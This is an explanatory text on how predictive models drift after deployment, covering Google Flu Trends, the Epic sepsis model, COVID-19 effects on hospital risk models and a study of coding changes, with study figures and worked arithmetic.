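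Lazer and his co-authors considered changes to Google's search engine a more likely cause. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, so someone who looked up flu might now see a link to a search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it reported that searches for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough" now returned possible diagnoses, which could prompt a further search on how to tell flu from a cold. If 1,000 people with flu each make one search, and a new link leads 300 of them to make a second, the count rises by 30% although no more people are ill. The model's formula treated the relation between searches and illness as fixed, but Google's engineers altered that relation whenever they changed what users saw.

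The timing fits, since the run of high estimates began about two months after the June 2011 report. Some direct evidence also comes from Google Correlate, a public tool for finding searches whose volume followed a given series. The team used it to find that searches for flu treatments and for the difference between flu and a cold closely followed the model's errors. However, people alarmed by the news might make the same searches. The timing is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Google reported 86 changes to its search engine in June and July 2012 alone, so an error that began in almost any month would have followed some change. The two causes could also have worked together, with news prompting a first search and a suggested link prompting a second.

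The model's age also appears to have contributed to the overestimates, based on figures in Google's own account. Copeland and colleagues refitted the same kind of model to data from 2003 to 2012, and the estimate for the week of 13 January 2013 fell from 10.56% to 8.21%. That removed almost two-fifths of the excess over the CDC's figure. The rest remained after the refit, so that winter's searches were probably unusual too. Flu was mild in 2011–12, which may also have mattered, because in a mild season any query that still followed winter more than flu would have pushed the estimate up.

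Outsiders could measure the errors, because both Google and the CDC published weekly figures, but they could not establish the cause. Google never released the list of queries. Copeland and colleagues explain that publishing it would have led people to search for those terms, distorting the estimates, and the incident in 2008 makes this plausible. But without the list, researchers could not count how often each query had risen, or when. Google Correlate worked only with national data, although Google had built the model on regional data, and it did not return any of the sample queries that Google had published. A direct test would require Google's internal logs, to compare searches that followed a suggested link with searches that users typed themselves. Google's account of the failure does not discuss changes to the search engine.

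Even the published estimates were hard to use. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, by the same team (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014), describes a data file that Google had labelled as the 2009 model's estimates for earlier years. For 20 September 2009, the file gave 1.458%, while Google's main page gave 4.254%. An archived copy of the website showed that the file held the 2008 model's results. The team tried to reach Google about the discrepancy but got no answer.

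*The Parable of Google Flu* points out that companies such as Twitter and Facebook also constantly re-engineer their services, so a relation that researchers find in one year's data may not hold in the next. Companies make these changes for their users and advertisers. Google ran both the search engine and the flu model, but when a model belongs to someone else, the engineers changing the service may not know that the model depends on the old version.

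### Revisions and reassessments

In August 2013 Google introduced a model intended to be less sensitive to news. Copeland and colleagues describe two changes. The first used a separate measure of media coverage of flu to reduce the influence of queries that rose with that coverage. The second changed how queries were combined. The old model summed them, so one popular query could move the whole estimate. The new one used Elastic Net, a form of regression that gives each query its own weight and keeps the weights small. For the week of 13 January 2013, Elastic Net would have given 5.82%, still above the CDC's 4.52%.

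Lazer and colleagues evaluated the new model over the 2013–14 season. Its estimates were too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and its peak was about 30% above the CDC's. Its average error was 0.211 percentage points, compared with 0.233 for a forecast based on older CDC figures and the time of year, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A forecast that combined the two and also used Google's recent errors had an average error of 0.085. With only about 30 weeks of national data, that improvement was not statistically significant either, but it was significant across the ten regions. The errors also remained autocorrelated in nine of the ten regions. The revision had lowered the estimates, but the model still left useful information in the CDC figures unused.

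Outside researchers had begun to build models that used this information. Santillana (2014) proposed a model that chose its search queries automatically and updated itself every week as new CDC data arrived. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) developed the idea further. According to an account on The Living Library, the ARGO model refits the relation between searches and flu to the most recent two years of data. It also includes the usual seasonal pattern and excludes winter search terms such as the Oscars. ARGO was more accurate than Google Flu Trends from March 2009 to July 2015. Google's last model, for the 2014–15 season, also took in CDC data as the season went on.

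*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) argues that critics had judged the service too harshly. Some doctors report late, so the CDC revises its figures for weeks or even months. Earlier studies compared Google's estimates with the final figures, but officials at the time had only the first release, which also contained errors. Google's estimates were still less accurate than the first release, with a mean squared error about 2.5 times as large when 2012–13 is excluded, but they were available about a week earlier.

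Kandula and Shaman then corrected each estimate with a standard statistical model that used the CDC figures and Google estimates from the preceding weeks. The correction reduced the mean squared error by 44% over four seasons. In 2012–13 it fell 89%, from 5.75 to 0.62, so a routine adjustment would have removed most of the error in the best-known failure. The last Google model was not clearly better than its predecessors, since its uncorrected error in 2014–15 was similar to that in most earlier seasons.

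An even simpler method may beat the uncorrected service. In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) tested a rule that forecasts that this week's share of flu-related doctor visits will equal the most recent week's. The rule was more accurate than Google Flu Trends in a comparison that, according to Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, covered March 2007 to August 2015. In practice, anyone using the rule would have had only the CDC's provisional figure for the most recent week.

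*Transparent modelling of influenza incidence* attributes the rule's success to its simplicity. In *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, Castle agrees that forecasters should test complex models against simple rules, but thinks the study confuses simplicity with adaptability. The history of Google's model supports her. Its formula was about as simple as a regression can be, with one input and one coefficient, but the coefficient and the list of queries stayed fixed for years. The one-week rule uses a new CDC figure every week, and ARGO, which is far more complex, also adapts.

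The search data was still useful. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* (2014) found that adding Google's estimates to past flu levels reduced the error on new weeks by 16% to 53%, depending on how much past data the model used. Kandula and Shaman also found that corrected estimates improved forecasts one to four weeks ahead, reducing the mean squared error from 0.76 to 0.61.

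### The end of publication, and search data since

The last public estimates cover the week of 9 August 2015. Eleven days later, Google announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) that it would stop maintaining its own website and would supply search data to Columbia University, Boston Children's Hospital and the CDC's flu division. Google told MobiHealthNews that the decision did not reflect a lack of confidence in the data's accuracy.

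Researchers now build their own models from search volumes that Google supplies. Kandula and Shaman report that their search-based estimates had no large errors in 2017–18 and 2018–19, two seasons with unusually large and long outbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *Much maligned Google Flu Trends service gets an AI reboot* reports that Google's researchers have also returned to the problem with a new AI method.

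All these models still depend on how Google's search engine works and what it suggests to users. Where official flu figures arrive every week, a model that is continually refitted to them can adjust to a change in the search engine even if no one knows what changed. In countries with no official flu tracking, where Stefansen hoped search data would also help, researchers would have no figures for fitting such a model or checking its estimates.

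## The Epic sepsis model: a score that meant different things in different hospitals

Hospitals have no official figure to check sepsis predictions against, whereas Google could check each flu estimate within two weeks. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) points out that no validated test settles the diagnosis, so anyone who builds or checks a sepsis model must first choose a definition. Epic Systems, whose records software runs in more than half of US hospitals, used billing codes to define sepsis in its first model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but University of Michigan researchers got 0.63 when they checked the model against clinical criteria.

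### What version 1 learned to predict

Epic built version 1 on 405,000 patient encounters, a term that covers hospital stays and emergency visits. They took place at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model is a penalized logistic regression. It has the same form as the loan formula earlier, but the fitting algorithm also charges a price for large weights. In one common form it minimises

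(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ Σ βⱼ²,

where the βⱼ are the weights and λ sets the price. The penalty guards against overfitting, but not against a fourth hospital that has different patients or treats them differently.

The inputs include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures, and medications such as antibiotics. At Michigan the software calculated a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

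Epic used billing codes to label sepsis cases. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, objects that billing practice varies between hospitals and between services within them. He adds that Epic set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. If nobody recognised a patient's sepsis, the hospital would probably not bill for it. The patient would then be labelled in the training data as not having sepsis, and the algorithm would learn to give similar patients low scores.

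Using antibiotic orders as an input causes a related problem. Doctors who suspect sepsis order antibiotics quickly, so the order is a good predictor of a later sepsis code. Suppose a feverish patient scores 4 at nine o'clock. At ten, a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, which raises the score to 9 and triggers an alert. At eleven, laboratory results show kidney failure, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who counts every score before eleven will credit the model with almost an hour's warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the alert. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, call this label leakage.

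### Michigan, before the pandemic

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The study counted a stay as sepsis if it met the CDC's surveillance criteria, or if it had a diagnosis code together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of one another. The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6. The table is calculated from the study's counts.

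| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases and issued alerts in nearly one in five hospital stays. About 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they looked only at each patient's first alert. An alert roughly doubled the odds of sepsis, from about 1:14 to 1:7.

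Many of the correct alerts concerned patients whom doctors were already treating. Wong and colleagues found that the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one in every 38 stays with an alert.

All this happened before COVID-19 and the surge in alerts in spring 2020. The Michigan stays came three to six years after Epic's training data, so the formula's age may have contributed to the gap. But age is a poor explanation for most of it, because later studies reproduced Epic's accuracy by testing the score differently. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2023 study by Cull and colleagues used diagnosis codes to define sepsis and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

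Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked for Epic, had already tested the model at five Colorado hospitals in 2017. They also used diagnosis codes, and the AUC was 0.73. At a threshold of 5, 44% of the flagged stays had a sepsis code, whereas only 12% of Michigan's alerts were correct. Much of that difference comes from the higher prevalence of sepsis in the Colorado data, where 18% of stays had a sepsis code. If an alert had raised the odds of sepsis as much at Michigan as in Colorado, about 20% of Michigan's alerts would have been correct. The rest of the gap arose because the model was worse at separating patients with and without sepsis at Michigan, where sepsis was defined differently.

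The Colorado study also found early evidence of the timing problem. The score reached the threshold a median of seven hours after staff drew blood for the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Bennett and colleagues suggest that the delay arose partly because the model did not run in emergency departments or on every ward.

In a comparison of nine hospitals between 2020 and mid-2022, covering more than 800,000 encounters, version 1 of the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other conditions in sicker patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

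### Scores from before treatment

Kamran and colleagues measured how much of version 1's accuracy depended on what clinicians had already done. For each of 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations from October 2018 to December 2020, they took the highest score within a chosen period, then moved the end of that period earlier. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

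| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row uses the same patients, formula and definition of sepsis. The AUC in the first row is higher than any Epic reported, and the AUC in the last row is no better than guessing. The timing of the scores could therefore account for the whole gap between Epic and Michigan. Timing matters in most cases, because in 85% of the stays with sepsis a clinician had placed such an order before the patient met the criteria.

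Leakage explains only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Less information is available early in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that excluded clinicians' orders and used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Since the comparison model's AUC fell by 0.09 and Epic's by 0.15, the shortage of early information may explain more than half of Epic's fall, and Epic's use of treatment data may explain the rest.

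The method may also make both models look weaker than they were. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours, while patients without it stayed a median of 86 hours, which gave them more chances to reach a single high score.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said a higher threshold, which reduces false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses.

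A higher threshold would have reduced the number of alerts at Michigan, but it would also have caught fewer than the 33% of sepsis cases that the hospital caught at a threshold of 6. It could not have changed the AUC of 0.63, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. Kamran and colleagues note that Michigan's threshold was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested.

Two county emergency departments in Houston used a threshold of 6 on Epic's recommendation. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) analysed the departments' 145,885 encounters from 2023. Within a six-hour window, the alert had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6%. The second figure is a strict measure because it counts an alert as false even if the patient had sepsis outside that window. Over the whole encounter, 31% of alerts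 went to patients with sepsis, but half of those alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Clinicians could see the alerts throughout and may have ordered more cultures and antibiotics because of them. Ostermayer and colleagues used such orders to define sepsis, so the alerts may have influenced which patients were labelled as having it.

Singh conceded that Epic's analysis was not wrong and said that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. The studies above support him. Epic's figures describe how well the score identifies patients whom the hospital will bill for sepsis. They could not show how well it identifies patients whose sepsis nobody has yet recognised, which a hospital needs to know if it buys the model to start treatment earlier.

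### Version 2 and the threshold

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it. It is trained to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires worsening organ function and a suspected infection, shown by orders for a culture and antibiotics. A hospital can refit the model to its own past patients.

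In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model locally. To compare the systems, they found the score cutoff at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
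| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of other patients flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

Version 1 ran in the background. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%, and version 2 did better at every site. Both versions scored the same patients over the same months, so the improvement came from the model and its tuning.

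The thresholds differ so much that a hospital cannot safely copy one from another. Write Sₕ(t) for the share of hospital h's sepsis patients whose score reaches t before sepsis begins. The study found that

S(14) at Michigan = S(37) at Emory = 60%.

Raising t can only lower S. If Michigan adopted Emory's 37, it would miss every sepsis patient whose highest score was between 14 and 36. Its staff would get fewer alerts, those alerts would probably be correct more often, and the additional missed cases would generate no alerts, so the change might well look like an improvement. If Emory adopted Michigan's 14, it would catch more than 60% of its cases but would get many more false alerts. Even the value of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation would catch less than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three hospitals.

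Local tuning is one likely reason for the spread. After each hospital refits the model to its own records, a score of 30 comes from a different formula in Michigan than in Atlanta. The score is also not a probability, so 30 does not mean a 30% risk at any hospital. Patients also differ between hospitals. The model did better at Emory and MetroHealth, where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department, than at the two specialist centres.

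The best threshold can vary even within one health system. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version 2 of the model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in 2024. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all patients but 18 for those admitted from the emergency department.

The 60% in the table also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would reduce the share caught there from 60% to about 42%.

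### How far version 2 still follows clinicians

When Wong and colleagues evaluated version 2 using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Version 2 improved on version 1, which lost its accuracy in the same kind of test.

At Mass General Brigham, the AUC under Sepsis-3 did not fall when researchers excluded scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order. They had already set Sepsis-3 onset at the earliest such order, so there were few scores left to exclude. They got a more informative result, an AUC of 0.75, when they used only scores from before the first lactate test order.

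The Sepsis-3 label still depends on clinicians, because a patient counts as a case only if someone orders a culture and antibiotics. Like billing codes, it leaves out patients whose sepsis went untreated, so the 2026 validation cannot show whether version 2 finds the cases that doctors miss altogether.

The choice of sepsis definition still affects the results. Dutta and colleagues compared one set of version 2 scores, from 198,494 encounters, with three standard definitions.

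| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |

A hospital could report any of these AUCs for the same model over the same months. SEP-1 gave the highest AUC, but at every threshold a larger share of alerts was correct under Sepsis-3, largely because SEP-1 counts fewer than half as many cases.

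### Counting patients or counting predictions

Most of these results are based on one score per patient, usually the highest before sepsis or discharge. But a model that runs every 15 minutes produces 96 scores a day for each patient, and staff have to respond to alerts as they arrive.

Suppose a patient develops sepsis 80 hours after admission and has had alerts at hours 2, 20, 45 and 76. If researchers count only the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, they record one correct alert and no false ones. If they check whether sepsis followed each alert within eight hours, they also record three false alerts. A patient who goes home after five hours has had little time to trigger a false alert.

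In a June 2026 preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues evaluated the model both per patient and per prediction, using 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals near Boston. The hospitals ran version 2 without local tuning and hid its scores from staff. The AUC was 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per prediction. The PPV was 14.5% per patient, or six false alerts for every true one, and about 4% per prediction, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

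Many hospitals mute further alerts for some hours after staff dismiss one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC per prediction dropped to 0.53. They suggest that early false alerts silenced later ones closer to the onset of sepsis.

The AUC of 0.62 is unusually low for version 2. Mass General Brigham's AUC per prediction was 0.84, also for sepsis within eight hours, and in the four-system study it ranged from 0.75 to 0.86 over four hours. Those hospitals had tuned the model, which probably explains part of the difference. The way the AUC was calculated may explain more of it. Tuttle and colleagues computed a separate AUC for each hour of the stay and averaged them, so they compared patients only with others at the same point in their stay. Near Boston, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, and scores were also highest soon after arrival. Pooling all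 hours therefore raises the AUC of a model that gives new arrivals higher scores than patients on their third day, even if its scores don't separate the new arrivals who will develop sepsis from those who won't.

The score produces many false alerts by any method that counts predictions. In the four-system study, staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began in the next four hours, or four to eight to find one that began at any time in the rest of the hospital stay. An alert may therefore justify putting a patient on a watch list, but it is weak grounds for starting treatment at once.

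### Hospitals still using version 1

Some evidence favours version 1. Cull and colleagues found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after one hospital introduced its alerts. Dutta and colleagues caution that the study compared periods before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alerts led staff to diagnose milder cases, the death rate among recorded cases would fall even if no more patients survived.

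Epic told researchers that in May 2025, 125 organizations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2. By August, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals had version 2, but more than 100 organizations still used version 1, four years after the Michigan study.

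## Hospital models during COVID-19 and after changes in record-keeping

Hospitals across the United States were running version 1 of the Epic sepsis model when COVID-19 arrived in early 2020. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts from November 2019 to April 2020 in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, which covered four health systems based in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri. They used an alert threshold of 6 at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case. From three weeks before that date to three weeks after it, the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, but the number of alerts per day rose by 43%.

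### Fewer patients, more alerts

| Start of week (days from first COVID-19 case) | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share of patients with an alert can rise even if no patient's score changes. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and people who come in for those are usually less ill than other patients and less likely to trigger an alert. Suppose that the fall of 3,525 patients between day −21 and day 21 consisted entirely of patients without alerts. The same 953 alerts would then be spread over 6,634 patients:

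953 / 6,634 = 14.4%.

The actual share rose from 9.4% to 20.5%. The departures alone could have produced at most 5.0 points of that 11.2-point rise, or about 45%. This is an upper limit because some of the absent patients would have had alerts too. The other 6.2 points come from 410 additional alerts a day, which would have added only 4.0 points if the hospitals had still had their original 10,159 patients.

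The weekly figures show that patient numbers fell before most of the rise in alerts. By the week starting on day 14, most of the fall in patient numbers was over, but alerts were only 9% above their level on day −21. Over the next three weeks, the number of patients barely changed while alerts rose by another 44%, presumably because COVID-19 patients were taking up more of the beds.

At an average hospital in the study, alerts rose from about 40 a day to 57. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its alerts when nurses complained that there were too many.

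### Whether the extra alerts were false

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter, calls the Michigan alerts spurious and says the pandemic fundamentally changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would make this a case of concept drift. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of every 100 patients with a certain fever, pulse and blood count used to have bacterial sepsis. COVID-19 then brings in another 100 patients with the same readings, of whom 5 have it. The model has no input for the new virus, so it gives all 200 the score that suited the original 100, although the chance of bacterial sepsis has dropped from 30% to 17.5%.

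Wong and colleagues instead say that the cancelled operations and the more severe illness of the remaining patients can account for the larger share of patients with alerts. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalized in the first wave died or had to move to intensive care. If these changes fully explain the increase, the model was working as intended, since sicker patients should trigger more alerts, and the proportion of correct alerts might even have risen.

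Karandeep Singh, who chaired the Michigan committee that switched off the alerts, is an author of both publications. He gives both explanations in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Comparing the model's positive predictive value before and during the surge could help decide between the explanations, but Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and the letter gives no figures for it. The word "spurious" therefore rests on clinical judgment. The mechanism is plausible, but these publications do not show how many of the extra alerts were wrong.

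The answer also depends on what counts as a correct alert. Sepsis can follow a viral infection, so an alert for a COVID-19 patient whose organs are starting to fail may be correct by a clinical definition. But it may be of little use, because many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, as Wong and colleagues point out.

Michigan had a good reason to pause the alerts in either case. Singh said nurses found the volume untenable, and a ward has limited staff to answer alerts, whether true or false. The pause also stopped any correct alerts the model was still producing, and neither publication measures any resulting harm.

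*Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* examined a similar change affecting models that predict death around the time of an operation. During the first wave, the hospital did fewer planned operations, and its patients had higher ASA scores, which anaesthetists use to grade how ill someone is before surgery. The mix of patients had almost returned to normal after the second wave, but anaesthetists had also begun to record the ASA score more often, and they kept doing so. The data going into a model that uses the score would therefore still have differed from the data before the pandemic.

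The surgical study also describes work by Duckworth and colleagues on a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. After the pandemic began, the model's AUC fell, but the area under its precision-recall curve, a summary of PPV at different levels of sensitivity, rose. The surgical study attributes both changes to a shift in the outcome. Because PPV rises with prevalence, a hospital that tracked only the precision-recall measure could have concluded that its model was improving.

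### Technology, population and behavior

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* sorts the common causes of dataset shift into three groups. The examples in the table come from the letter and its supplement.

| Group | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Measuring devices, diagnosis codes, records software | A more sensitive blood test for heart damage is positive in many patients who have not had a heart attack |
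| Population and setting | Who the patients are, which diseases they have, how doctors treat them | A city hospital takes over rural practices; the spread of statins makes older estimates of heart risk inaccurate |
| Behavior | What patients and staff do, and what staff record | People without symptoms ask for tests after a celebrity's diagnosis |

The groups describe causes, while covariate shift, label shift and concept drift describe effects on the data. Hospitals can often see the causes more easily than the effects, since someone on staff usually knows about a new test or a takeover. One event can belong to several groups. COVID-19, for example, changed the patient population by bringing sicker patients into hospitals, and it changed behavior by keeping other patients away from their clinics.

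### Missing blood tests at the University of Pennsylvania

A model for cancer patients at the University of Pennsylvania appears to have been disrupted because patients stayed away from clinics. The model, built from gradient-boosted trees, estimates the chance that an outpatient will die within 180 days. Since January 2019 the health system has used it to prompt doctors to talk with patients whose estimated risk is above 10% about their wishes for end-of-life care. Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, analysed 237,336 visits to 18 clinics.

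| | January 2019–February 2020 | June–December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a risk above 10% | 35.0% | 28.2% |
| Average predicted risk | 13.2% | 11.0% |
| Sensitivity | 58.8% | 42.3% |
| Telemedicine visits | 0.01% | 26.4% |
| Visits with no preceding laboratory tests | 17.7% | 24.1% |

Of every 100 patients who died within 180 days, the model flagged about 59 before the pandemic and 42 later. In the KFF Health News article *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*, Parikh said the tool failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that a patient needed. Some of those conversations might have spared patients unnecessary chemotherapy. These failures were harder to notice than the flood of alerts the Michigan nurses received, because doctors saw nothing when the model missed a patient.

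KFF Health News reports that the model became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die. The nearest figure in the preprint is a 6.8-point fall in the share of visits flagged as high-risk. That share could fall without the model getting worse, for example if patients were healthier. Sensitivity fell more, by 16.5 points, or by about 12 points when the researchers picked a random visit for each patient in each period instead of the first one.

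The patients do not seem to have been healthier, since their age, other illnesses, laboratory values and overall death rate were similar in both periods. Parikh and colleagues suspect the cause was the drop in laboratory testing and the move to telemedicine. In late 2020, patients with no preceding laboratory tests had an average predicted risk of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% for the others. Before the pandemic, patients without recent tests probably lacked them because their doctors saw no need, but during it they could have been seriously ill and afraid to come in.

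Other research supports the idea that models learn from the act of testing. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, cites a study by Agniel and colleagues in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much the missing tests contributed at Pennsylvania. If the share of visits without tests had stayed at 17.7%, and each group had kept its late-2020 average, the overall average risk would have been

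0.177 × 1.5% + 0.823 × 14.0% = 11.8%,

instead of the actual 11.0%. The increase in visits without tests therefore accounts for about 0.8 of the 2.2-point fall. Telemedicine adds little, because its patients' average risk was only 0.9 points below that of patients seen in person. More than half of the fall is left over. Patients who did have tests may have had fewer of them, which this calculation would miss, or their illnesses may have differed in ways the records don't capture. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on cancer burden or on how well patients could manage daily activities.

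The peer-reviewed version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), adds that overall discrimination and calibration did not markedly decline. Sensitivity can still fall sharply in that case. If a patient's estimate slips from 11% to 9%, the patient may keep almost the same place in the ranking, so the AUC hardly changes, but the doctor no longer gets a prompt because the estimate is below the 10% threshold. Average calibration must have worsened somewhat if the predicted risk fell by two points while the death rate held steady, and even an error that small matters when many patients are close to the threshold.

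The model partly recovered without any repair. From June to December 2020, the share of high-risk visits rose by about 0.8 points a month, which Parikh and colleagues attribute to the return of routine care.

### Fewer outcomes to predict among US veterans

Every week, the US Veterans Health Administration uses its Care Assessment Needs score to rate more than five million veterans by their risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. The model is a logistic regression fitted to records from 2016. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), Kolla, Linn and colleagues recalculated the scores for each December from 2016 to 2020. The AUC stayed stable, but among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalized or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% in the 2016 group to 14.3% in the 2020 group, which meant about 18,300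 more false positives.

The inputs had changed too. Veterans had fewer hospital stays and office visits and more telehealth, and several laboratory and vital-sign measurements had shifted. But when Kolla and colleagues refitted the model without the shifted inputs, the decline was no smaller.

Arithmetic suggests why. The score is a percentile rank, so it always flags about 10% of veterans, however many of them are going to fall ill. The PPV is therefore

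PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / 0.10.

Prevalence fell from 3.76% to 2.97%, while sensitivity was about 48% in both years. If sensitivity had not changed, the PPV would still have dropped from 18.2% to 14.4%. The lower prevalence explains nearly all the decline.

Kolla and colleagues link the decline to the pandemic, but the dates only partly support this. The PPV fell from 18.4% for the December 2018 scores to 15.7% for the December 2019 scores. The 90-day follow-up for the 2019 scores ended in March 2020, so the pandemic could have affected only its last weeks. About two-thirds of the decline had already happened by then. Their comparison of the pre-pandemic years ends with the 2018 scores, so it does not cover this drop, and the cause remains unclear.

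The label may have changed meaning for the 2020 scores. Kolla and colleagues mention that quarantine can reduce hospitalizations. A veteran who was ill enough for hospital but stayed at home would count as a false positive, even though the model had correctly identified someone in poor health.

### An old model and a new coding system

Record-keeping can also change while patients and their care stay the same. STAT, a health news site, worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to test how the performance of sepsis models changes over time. *AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022) gives the technical account. The team used the records of about 50,000 intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2008 to 2019. They fitted models to the first three years, then tested how well the models predicted sepsis six hours ahead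 in later years.

Some of the models used inputs similar to those of Epic's model, which has more than 40, including diagnoses. Others used only age and six vital signs, such as heart rate and temperature, which are the inputs to a model from the company Dascena. For each set of inputs, the team fitted a logistic regression and a recurrent neural network, which processes the hourly measurements in order. The table gives the AUC.

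| Inputs and type of model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's inputs, network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic's inputs without diagnosis codes, network | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic's inputs, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
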